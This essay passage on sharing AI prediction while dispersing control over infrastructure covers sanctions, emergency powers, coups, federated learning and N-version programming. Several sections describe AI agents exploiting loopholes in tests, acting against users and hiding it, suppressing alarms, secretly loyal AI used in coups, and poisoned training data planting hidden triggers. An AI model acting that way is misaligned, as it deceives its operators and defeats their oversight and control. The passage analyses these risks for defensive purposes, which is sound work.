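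No public record settles the question. The answer may matter less than the argument suggests, because the sanctions put legal pressure on the company whatever it wanted. A government can therefore gain control over a foreign institution's service without owning or running it.

OFAC's *International Criminal Court Designation and General Licenses* (2026) records that on 9 October 2026 the United States put the International Criminal Court itself on its sanctions list and issued four licences for continued dealings with it. One licence allows most ordinary transactions, but only until 7 April 2027. According to National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself*, the State Department said it might adjust that licence depending on whether member countries make "meaningful progress" on American concerns, which is a threat to withdraw it. Another licence lets companies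 keep providing cloud services and business software with no stated end date, though not to officials who are under sanctions themselves.

The court has replaced Microsoft's office software with the German-made openDesk, according to Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty*. That makes it less dependent on Microsoft, but the court can't replace everything. One of its judges, Nicolas Guillou, says he can't use Visa, Mastercard or most digital services.

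Companies also withdraw services to stop abuse. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some services to a unit in Israel's defence ministry, after The Guardian alleged that the unit had used them for mass surveillance of Palestinians' phone calls. Smith told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft, like every company, decides what to offer its customers. Even people who approve of this decision should ask who could overrule Microsoft if it made a bad one.

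### Safety data in the hands of the police

In 2020 Singapore introduced TraceTogether, a system for finding people who had been near someone with COVID-19. Phones and small tokens exchanged coded signals over Bluetooth and stored them for up to 25 days. If a user tested positive, the health authorities could use these signals to identify the user's contacts. Ministers promised that the data would be used only for contact tracing.

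In January 2021, when nearly 80% of residents had joined, a minister told Parliament that the police could also demand the data for criminal investigations. They had already sought it in a murder case. Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister responsible for the system, said he had not thought of the criminal procedure law when he gave his assurance. In February Parliament limited police use to seven categories of serious crime. Two years later the government shut the system down and deleted the data, except for records connected with the murder case.

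The government's defence of its policy was partly reasonable, since few people would want the police to ignore evidence about a murder. But residents had joined on a different understanding and could not take back the data they had already shared. Such a policy can also weaken future safety systems, because people who expect the police to see their data may leave the next system switched off.

Electricity data can also reach the police. A publicly owned utility in Sacramento, California, searched its customers' smart-meter records for unusually high use and passed leads to police looking for illegal cannabis growers. In 2025 a judge ruled that these sweeps were unlawful because the police were searching whole neighbourhoods without evidence of a particular crime. An AI model that predicts which transformer will overload needs much the same readings and would make such searches easier.

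### Powers that outlast the emergency

France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015 and extended it six times. By the time it ended two years later, a new law had given officials permanent or renewable versions of several emergency powers, such as searching homes and restricting people's movements. Lawmakers made the remaining temporary measures permanent in 2021.

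In a similar dispute in the United States, the Department of Energy used an emergency authority in May 2025 to keep a Michigan coal plant open days before its planned closure. Such orders last up to 90 days, and the department renewed this one in August and November. The department said the region was at risk of electricity shortages, while Michigan's attorney general argued that there was no emergency.

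Short deadlines give less protection than they seem to. If officials renew a 90-day power nine times out of ten, it lasts an average of ten periods, or about two and a half years. They have a reason to keep renewing it, because people will blame them if the power lapses and disaster follows, while the harm from an unnecessary renewal falls mostly on others. With an AI system, the utility may also have dismissed the staff who used to do the work. Governments do sometimes give up such systems, as Singapore did with TraceTogether, but TraceTogether had a single purpose and no essential service depended on it.

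### Staff who can refuse

An order to misuse infrastructure has usually needed people to carry it out. During South Korea's six hours of martial law in December 2024, the interior minister telephoned the head of the national fire agency, who later testified that the minister had raised cutting off water and electricity to several news organisations. The minister denied ordering it, and nobody cut off either supply. It isn't certain that officials' reluctance prevented this, because parliament voted to end martial law within hours, but their slow response gave parliament time to act.

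Suppose an order needs 20 people, each of whom has a 10% chance of refusing, and one refusal stops it. If they decide independently, somebody refuses 88% of the time. If software does most of the work and the order needs only two people, that falls to 19%. In practice, staff influence one another, and a manager can replace someone who refuses. In the Reuters account of Kherson, the order surprised some Starlink employees, but the staff complied.

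Refusals can also do harm, as when an engineer refuses a lawful order to disconnect an overloaded line or an official delays a flood alert. Automating a task therefore removes some harmful refusals along with the good ones. Losing people's chance to refuse is worst for actions that rarely need to be taken quickly, such as cutting off one newspaper's electricity.

### Bostrom's argument for strong monitoring

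These dangers are reasons to limit what any central authority can see and do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives an argument in the other direction in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventions to balls drawn from an urn. Most have been helpful or mixed, but nobody knows whether the urn contains one that would destroy the civilisation that draws it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear explosion from common materials. The argument has four main steps:

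1. If technological development continues, people may discover something that makes mass destruction easy or strongly tempting.
2. Governments today cannot reliably stop small groups from secretly preparing an attack, and the world has no reliable way to make all countries cooperate.
3. People's motives vary so much that some would use such a technology even at great cost to themselves.
4. Stopping all dangerous research or changing everyone's motives is probably not feasible, so safety would require extremely effective policing, global governance or both.

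Bostrom uses "destruction" to mean something at least as bad as killing 15% of the world's population, or halving world economic output for more than a decade. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. AI checks the recordings for signs of an attack and passes them to human officers. Bostrom does not recommend building this now. He does not claim the hypothesis is true, but he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

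The second and third steps are the strongest, since terrorists already exist and police miss some of them. The first is a guess about technology that nobody has invented. The fourth is the weakest, because controls on a few scarce materials or machines might be enough. Laboratories that synthesise DNA, for example, can check orders for dangerous sequences without recording anyone's private life.

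Errors are a serious problem for such a system. Suppose one person in 10 million, or 800 people worldwide, is preparing an attack, and the AI detects 99% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everyone else. It flags 8 million innocent people, or about 10,000 for every real attacker, and still misses eight attackers. If any of those eight could destroy civilisation alone, the system has failed despite watching everybody. Human reviewers could clear many of the innocent people, but they would have to look further into those people's lives to do it.

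A ruler could also abuse the recordings by using them to find opponents. Bostrom acknowledges this and suggests requiring several independent bodies to approve each use, which helps as long as they remain independent. The economist Bryan Caplan, in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), worries that a worldwide dictatorship could be permanent. He argues that the example of freer and richer countries helped to undermine past dictatorships, and that a worldwide one would face no such comparison. If a worldwide monitoring system had a 0.5% chance each year of falling into a tyrant's hands, and nobody could ever take it back, the chance of this happening within a century would be about 39%.

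Even if accepted, the four steps only give a reason to monitor technologies that could kill hundreds of millions of people. They offer little support for collecting household electricity data to prevent ordinary blackouts, because blackouts do vastly less harm and there are other ways to prevent them.

### Seizing power with fewer people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a small group take over a country. Leaders who seize power illegally have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate. In August 1991, for example, elite Soviet troops declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed. AI that can do the work of soldiers and officials would remove much of the need for their cooperation.

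"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three dangers. The head of a state or company could replace staff with AI systems that obey that person rather than the law. Someone could make an AI system secretly loyal to them, so that it appears to serve everyone until they need its help. Or a few people could have access to AI much more capable than anyone else's, and use it to plan, hack or develop weapons. For infrastructure, secret loyalty is perhaps the most worrying. If many power and telephone companies bought the same compromised system, the person it was loyal to could cut off communications across the country at the start of a coup.

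Developers could train AI systems to refuse illegal orders. Such a system would have no job or family to protect, so it might refuse more reliably than a frightened official. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules of this kind, together with audits for hidden loyalties and wider access to advanced AI. But whoever controls the training may be able to remove the refusal from every copy at once, whereas twenty officials have to be persuaded or replaced separately.

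Other replies question how close the danger is, because police, courts and rival companies would have AI too, and most soldiers and repair crews are still human. Nobody has yet carried out a coup of the kind the paper describes, so its argument rests on a forecast of what AI will be able to do and on the history of coups carried out without AI. That history is strong evidence that cooperation matters, but the forecast is much less certain. Even so, the remedies are a fairly small burden compared with the harm they might prevent.

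### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, describes a slower process in which nobody has to seize power. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do more of what these people do, institutions that rely on AI will often outcompete those that rely on people. People may still vote and choose what to buy, but with less effect. Losing influence in one area can also speed up its loss in another, for example when companies that need few workers use their wealth to shape the law.

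A strike like the one by Chile's truck owners in 1972 would have little force if trucks drove themselves. A government facing a dangerous strike might welcome this, but workers with a just complaint would also lose leverage.

Machines have replaced most human labour before, on farms for instance, without making people powerless. Kulveit and co-authors would say this was because displaced farm workers found other work that society needed, whereas AI might eventually do nearly all of it. States that live on oil revenue offer a partial test, because they depend less on taxpayers. Many are undemocratic, but Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and has kept them, which suggests that institutions built early can survive.

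AI systems might instead do what their owners want, so that the owners gain the influence other people lose. Control would then be concentrated among some people rather than lost by humanity as a whole. The difference would be small for a customer who can't get a power company to listen.

### When the AI system holds the control

A coup or gradual disempowerment can happen even if the AI system has no aims of its own. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control without AI gaining it. For example, if a water utility's model fails and nobody remembers how to run the plant by hand, the staff have lost control of the water supply.

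An AI system could still hold control in practice if it could act across a whole grid, operators could not override it in time, and its actions served a goal the operators had not chosen. This could happen without anything like ambition. For example, a system rewarded for keeping the number of alarms low might learn to suppress them.

AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, have shown similar behaviour. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists dozens of cases in which an agent acted clearly against its user's intention. In many of them, the agent also hid what it was doing. In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which measures how often agents exploit loopholes instead of doing the task properly. The best models rarely exploited loopholes, while the worst did so in more than half of the tests, according to iAfrica's *New Independent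 Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

These rates do not transfer directly to infrastructure, because they come from tests that give an agent an opportunity to cheat, and they depend heavily on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* shows that CheatBench, from the Center for AI Safety, produced considerably higher rates for some of the same companies' models. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe cases in only a small share of real programming sessions. Finding a hidden answer key is also very different from opening a breaker, and most AI in control systems is predictive software that can't plan such an action.

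The real rate of rule-breaking on a power grid could be much lower, but it would have to be very low for violations to be rare. If an agent handled 500 outage requests a night, about as many as the Californian tool reportedly analyses, and broke a rule on one in 10,000, it would break one every 20 nights on average. That is tolerable if staff check each result or the equipment rejects unsafe commands, but much less so if the agent can also change the logs staff would use to check it.

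### The case for one strong public authority

Dividing control among many organisations can leave each of them too weak to resist a powerful company. In the early 1930s eight holding companies controlled nearly three-quarters of America's private electricity business. Each state regulated the utilities within its borders, but the states failed to control the holding companies, which operated across state lines and could charge their own subsidiaries inflated fees. In 1935 Congress gave a federal regulator power over the holding companies, and it broke them up. By 1958 the number of registered holding companies had fallen from 216 to 18, and most of those left ran connected systems in one region.

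Cloud computing may have a similar problem today. Computer Weekly's *UK reliance on US big tech companies is 'national security risk'* reports that Britain's competition regulator estimated the country could be paying up to £500 million a year more than it would in a more competitive market. Hundreds of public bodies bargaining alone are unlikely to change that. A national regulator could set common terms, and a public owner would have no shareholders who gain from overcharging. Voters can also remove a government but not a software supplier's board.

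This is a strong argument against relying on dispersion alone. But public ownership did not stop Sacramento's utility from passing customers' data to the police, and a ministry that owns the system may be reluctant to investigate it. Elected governments held both the French and the Michigan emergency powers. The regulator of 1935 was better placed because it did not run the power plants, so it could punish the companies without having to defend its own conduct.

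Public control also works best for people who can vote for the government in charge. Ukrainians cannot vote in American elections, and neither can most of the ICC's judges or the people in its member countries. If the United States had owned Starlink, it would have been clearer who limited Starshield in October, but Ukraine would have had no more say in the decision. A second supplier in another country protects a foreign user better, provided the user can switch before the loss of the first does serious damage.

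## Can prediction be shared while control stays dispersed?

To a large extent it can, but operators have to combine several designs, because each one disperses part of a system and leaves the rest shared:

| Design | What it disperses | What stays shared | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central forecast, local action | Decision authority | Data and model | Staff in every region, and time for them to act |
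| Joint ownership | Ownership | Data and model | Slow agreement among the owners |
| Federated learning | Raw data | The model | Lower accuracy when sites differ, and exposure to bad updates |
| Several independently built models | The model | The task description, and often the training data | Paying for every model |
| Staged release | The moment when a change takes effect | The model, once the release is complete | Delay to good updates |
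| Bounded actions | Part of the decision authority | Data and model | Slower response to a real emergency |
| Local fallback | The ability to run the service alone | Everything, in normal operation | Equipment, staff and drills |

### A forecast that 35 countries pay for

The European weather centre ECMWF combines central forecasting with local action and joint ownership. ECMWF's *Member States* lists 23 full members and 12 co-operating states, which provide most of its budget in shares based on national income. The members' national weather services can use all of its forecast data, according to ECMWF's *Who we are*, and the members can use a quarter of its supercomputer.

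The full members govern the centre through a Council, to which each sends two representatives. ECMWF requires one of them to come from the country's weather service, so people who depend on the forecasts help to set the strategy. Some Council decisions need the support of two-thirds of the members, and those supporters must together pay at least two-thirds of the contributions. This prevents a few rich countries or many small ones from forcing such a decision through. Any eight of the 23 members can block one, and so can a smaller group that pays more than a third of the total.

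ECMWF provides forecasts, while national weather services issue warnings and national or local officials act on them, for example by ordering evacuations. An error in an ECMWF forecast reaches every member, but a forecaster in Spain can compare the forecast with American and British models and with local radar.

Joint ownership slows decisions. ECMWF's Council meets twice a year, according to the centre's *Governance*, and a director-general runs the centre between meetings. That is fast enough for choosing a supercomputer but not for settling a dispute during a storm. Still, members can vote on decisions they dislike, whereas Ukraine had no vote when its Starlink terminals were limited.

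### Keeping the data at home

Electricity companies have better reasons than weather services to keep their data private, because a list of a grid's weakest points would help an attacker far more than a rainfall record would. The warning from CISA and its partner agencies about central stores of operational data applies especially to network diagrams and safety logic, which stay accurate for years. Even a voltage reading that matters for only a few seconds may leave a statistical trace that lasts much longer in a model trained on it.

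Federated learning lets utilities train a common model without pooling their raw data. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, developed it at Google for use on phones. The training repeats four steps many times:

1. A central server sends the current model to the participating sites.
2. Each site trains the model further on its own records.
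3. Each site sends back the changed model, but not the records.
4. The server averages the changed models into a new one.

A model of this kind is a long list of numbers, called weights. If site k holds nₖ of the n training examples, and wₖ stands for its weights after local training, the new shared model is

w = Σ (nₖ/n) wₖ

where the sum covers all participating sites. For example, three utilities with 100, 300 and 600 examples might finish a round with values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 for one particular weight. The server then sets that weight to 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.44.

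*FedAvgIm* (Hoang, Hollweg and colleagues, 2026) tested federated learning on nine simulated inverters, which connect solar farms and batteries to the grid. Engineers need to know how each inverter reacts to small disturbances, but manufacturers often keep the control software secret and measurements can take hours. Each site had only 40 to 390 measurements. The federated model was nearly as accurate as one trained on all the data in one place. At every site, it was more accurate than a model trained only on that site's data, most clearly at the site with 40 measurements. When the inverters differed much more from one another, the advantage over local training shrank, and the worst-served inverter got much poorer predictions.

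Models trained on pooled raw data can still predict better. *Collaborative System Failure Prognostics via Federated Longitudinal-Survival Modeling* (2026) compares federated, local and centralised training on records of engine failures.

The researchers divided the records among ten sites. On one dataset, the worst isolated site had a typical error of 37 operating cycles, compared with 18 for the federated model. But centralised training clearly outperformed federated training on two of the four datasets.

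Sites also have to trust the server to some extent. McMahan and colleagues note that an update from a simple language model can reveal exactly which words a user typed, although larger and denser models leak less.

The bigger limitation is that federated learning disperses the data but not the model. Every site has to begin each round with the same weights, because McMahan and colleagues got bad results when they averaged two models trained from different starting points. If the finished model predicts badly in a heat wave, it will do so at every utility that uses it. In the earlier example of twenty regions, where one shared model gave an expected squared harm of 2.0 and separate models gave 0.55, federated training would still give 2.0. Each region could train the finished model further on its own records, as Ryd and Nearing did for rivers, but any gap common to all the records would remain.

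A participant could also deliberately corrupt the shared model. *ProtegoFed* (2026) reports that a language model began to learn a hidden trigger when about 2% of the training samples across all sites were poisoned. If twenty regions contributed equally and power-grid models were as vulnerable as that language model, one region could reach 2% by corrupting 40% of its own records.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, argue that researchers often exaggerate this danger by assuming that attackers take part in every round. If a server picks 10 of 100 phones at random, an attacker needs to control about 70 of the 100 to be almost sure of having at least four in a given round. This is less reassuring for utilities than for phones, because a group of twenty utilities would probably use every member in every round, as Hoang and colleagues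 did with their nine inverters. Of the 14 federated learning platforms that Chen and colleagues list, 11 have no explicit defence against poisoned updates.

### Models built by separate teams

Operators could instead pay several teams to each build a program, then run the programs side by side and follow the majority. Engineers call this N-version programming. If three programs fail independently, and each fails on one input in 1,000, two or more fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

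In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Working separately, students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

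Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, about ten times as often as independent programs would have. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. Four students had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. The most experienced real-time programmer also made several mistakes that others made. Knight and Leveson concluded that the method might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless, and they pointed out that they had tested a single problem.

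*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. The study used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 versions passed the entry test. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Models from several companies made the same geometrical mistake.

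Voting still helped. The average version failed on 387 of the million inputs, while the average group of three failed on 131. However, one very poor version accounted for more than half of the individual failures, and without it the average version's count would have been about 173. Much of the improvement therefore came from outvoting one bad program. If all 48 versions had failed independently, the average group of three would have failed on about 0.3 inputs in a million.

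*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern across 224 programming problems and twelve models. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all the programs, voting achieved less than 30% of that improvement. Using different models mattered much more than using different programming languages or prompts. A utility that wants diversity should therefore ask which underlying model each vendor uses.

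Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, cautions that models may agree more often than chance predicts simply because some questions are hard for all of them. Knight and Leveson had already observed that why programs fail together doesn't matter to the people who run a system. That is true when operators estimate the risk, but they need to know the cause to choose a remedy. If every model forecasts a certain kind of storm poorly, another vendor's model will add little, while an upstream river gauge may help a lot.

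Two programs can be useful even without a vote if there is a safe fallback when they disagree. Knight and Leveson describe an Airbus A310 system in which two programs control the slats and flaps on the wings. If their outputs differ by too much, the system disconnects and the crew uses backup procedures to land safely. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, the signals turned red when two programs disagreed. A waterworks can similarly keep yesterday's chemical dose for a few hours. But operators who are losing control of a power grid's voltage have no equivalent fallback, so a disagreement between models would alert them to a problem without showing them what to do.

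### Slow releases and small commands

CrowdStrike began releasing detection rules in stages after its failure in 2024, and a vendor can release a new version of an AI model the same way. If the vendor installs the new version in one of the twenty regions first and it fails immediately, the squared harm is 1 instead of 400.

A trial can reveal only the faults that occur while it is running. A model that mishandles missing data may seem to work perfectly until a telecoms link drops out. If that happens on one day in 100, a week's trial has about a 7% chance of exposing the fault, and a 100-day trial has only a 63% chance. Engineers with a test bench can cut the link on purpose. CISA and its partners advise operators to start on equipment built for testing, move on to more realistic hardware, and only then try the model in the live service. An operator can also run a new model beside the old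 one for several months without letting it issue commands. This is safer, but customers have to wait longer for better predictions.

Bounded actions limit what a model can do after its release. Simpler equipment that checks every command should enforce these limits, because a faulty model may exceed limits that exist only in its own software. Sharma and Pursiainen point to international technical guidance on surrounding AI-controlled equipment with safety functions that don't use AI.

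A waterworks might let its AI tool set the chlorine dose anywhere between 0.5 and 2 milligrams per litre, but change it by no more than 0.1 an hour. Starting from 1, a faulty model would need ten hours to reach the upper limit, which would give staff time to notice. The hourly limit would also delay the response to real contamination, so staff would need a way to raise the dose themselves. Tight limits on AI operators in RAND's simulated grid probably also blocked useful large corrections.

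If each of twenty regions lets the shared model disconnect 50 MW without approval, one error can disconnect 1,000 MW at once. Regional limits are therefore not enough, and someone who can see the whole grid also has to limit the combined change.

### Fallbacks and the people who run them

Now give each of the twenty regions a fallback that fails one time in ten. The shared model still fails with probability 0.5% a year, and when it does, two regions lose power on average. If the fallbacks fail independently, the number of regions that lose power has a variance of 20 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 1.8, so the expected squared harm is

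0.005 × (1.8 + 2²) ≈ 0.03

If the fallbacks all work or all fail together, there is a one in ten chance of losing every region, and the expected squared harm is

0.005 × 0.1 × 20² = 0.2

Both figures are far below the original 2.0. But regions with separate models could have fallbacks as well, which makes for a fairer comparison:

| Expected squared harm | Fallbacks fail independently | Fallbacks fail together |
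|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Twenty separate models | 0.04 | 0.06 |

The shared model is slightly better if the fallbacks fail independently, but more than three times as bad if they fail together. It loses its advantage when the fallbacks succeed or fail together in more than about 8% of cases.

Fallbacks are likely to fail together if the regions bought the same backup software, sent their staff on the same course or all let the same skills fade. A very reliable model makes the loss of skill worse because it gives staff little practice. If the model fails once in 200 years on average, someone who works in a control room for 30 years has only a 14% chance of seeing it fail. CISA and its partners warn that heavy reliance on AI can cause staff to lose the manual skills they need in an outage. They recommend teaching people to check a model's output against other evidence,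 such as vibration, temperature, voltage or what they can see and hear.

Drills provide the missing practice and also expose hidden faults, such as an expired password or a procedure that only a retired technician understood. If such faults arise λ times a year and the region holds a drill every T years, each fault goes unnoticed for half the interval on average. The fallback is then out of order for a share of the time equal to roughly

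λT/2

With one hidden fault every five years and a drill every year, this is 10%, the figure in the example. Drills every three months would reduce it to 2.5%. After ten years without a drill, the chance that at least one hidden fault has arisen is 86%.

The timing of drills matters too. If all twenty regions hold their yearly drill on the same day, a fault that affects every fallback can go unnoticed for almost a year. If they take turns, there is a drill somewhere about every 18 days, and a common fault should be found within weeks, provided the regions tell one another what went wrong.

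A drill held when demand is low may not show whether a backup can handle a normal load. The FAA's telephone hotline kept flights departing overnight in January 2023, but daytime traffic overwhelmed it. Sharma and Pursiainen write that stress and too much information impair people's judgement in a crisis, and they recommend substantial investment in simulations and exercises. These take staff away from other work, and a drill on live equipment can itself cause an outage. A utility that counts the savings from AI should also count the staff time and outage risk of these exercises.

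The fallback can also be an AI system. In *An Interpretable Federated Learning Control Framework Design for Smart Grid Resilience* (2025), local controllers in a simulated ten-generator grid learn to imitate a central controller and take over where it no longer works. In a later simulation, *Inertia-Informed Federated Learning Control Framework for Distributed Smart Grid Resilience* (2026) put local controllers in charge of nine of the ten generators. Trained on only one fault, they stabilised the grid after three of four new ones. This is promising, but one failure in four tests is a higher rate than the one in ten assumed above. A controller that learns by imitation may also copy the central controller's mistakes, so it protects against a lost connection better than against a wrong decision.

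### The joint guidance of December 2025

CISA's guidance with eight other agencies from seven countries turns several of these ideas into advice for operators. Its main recommendations on control are:

- Send data out of the control network to the AI system, without giving that system a permanent way back in.
- Limit how far AI can actively control equipment without a human in the loop.
- Set thresholds of performance and safety below which the plant returns to ordinary automation or manual control.
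- Make vendors agree on when operators can switch AI features off, and leave the switch with the operator.

One-way data flow gives strong protection, because an attacker who takes over the forecasting system can't use the same connection to reach the pumps. It also prevents the AI system from sending commands directly to the pumps. That suits forecasting and advice, but a tool that acts alone, like Swissgrid's, needs a separate and carefully guarded route for its commands.

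A threshold for returning to manual control should cover missing output as well as bad output. In 2003, FirstEnergy's alarm program stopped producing alarms. An off switch is also less useful if the plant can't run without the feature it turns off. The agencies therefore suggest asking whether a vendor's product can work on site without a constant internet connection. That ability would also weaken any threat by the vendor to withdraw its service.

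The agencies are firmest about large language models, which they say should almost certainly not make safety decisions in operational technology. On most other points they let operators set the thresholds, including how well a fallback must perform, which is reasonable for advice that covers both dams and traffic lights. But the advice is for individual operators, and twenty of them could follow it carefully and still choose the same model and backup product.

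### How much time there is to act

The time available for a response decides where authority can sit:

| Time to act | Example | Who or what can decide | What a shared system can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Cutting off a short-circuited line | A local device with preset rules | Better rules, set in advance |
| Seconds | Holding down a sudden rise in voltage | Automatic equipment, within limits | Early warning that the grid is weak |
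| Minutes | Relieving an overloaded line | A control-room operator | A forecast and a recommended remedy |
| Hours | Warning a town about a flood | Local, regional or national officials | A forecast of where the water will go |
| Days or longer | Moving repair crews before a storm | Any level, including several countries together | A common forecast for planning |

When a grid has to respond within milliseconds, even the time it takes to send data to a control centre matters. *Edge-to-Cloud Computations-as-a-Service in Software-Defined Energy Networks for Smart Grids* (2025) reports a test in which a centrally controlled system took 150 milliseconds to detect a fault, a local model took 90 and a federated model took 35. One cycle of a European grid's current lasts 20 milliseconds, so the central system needed more than seven cycles and the federated one fewer than two. The central system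 also used simpler detection rules, so transmission time doesn't explain the whole difference.

A central operator can stay informed even when detection is local. *Cyber-Physical Anomaly Detection in IoT-Enabled Smart Grids Using Machine Learning* (2026) describes a design in which substation equipment makes the first check and sends only alarms or compressed readings to the central operator.

Sharma and Pursiainen also take the stakes into account, so they want a person's approval before a system restores service. For steady operation and predictive maintenance, they would let the system act while a person watches and can take back control. They expect one system to switch between these arrangements as conditions change, which is possible only if staff can interrupt it and take over in time.

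More time makes it possible for people to decide, and for local staff to check a central forecast before they act on it. In Spain in 2025, staff had only 79 seconds to connect the remaining reactors by hand, and a reliable warning at noon would have given them half an hour. But more time does not by itself settle who should decide. Valencia's officials had hours, and the phone alert was still late.
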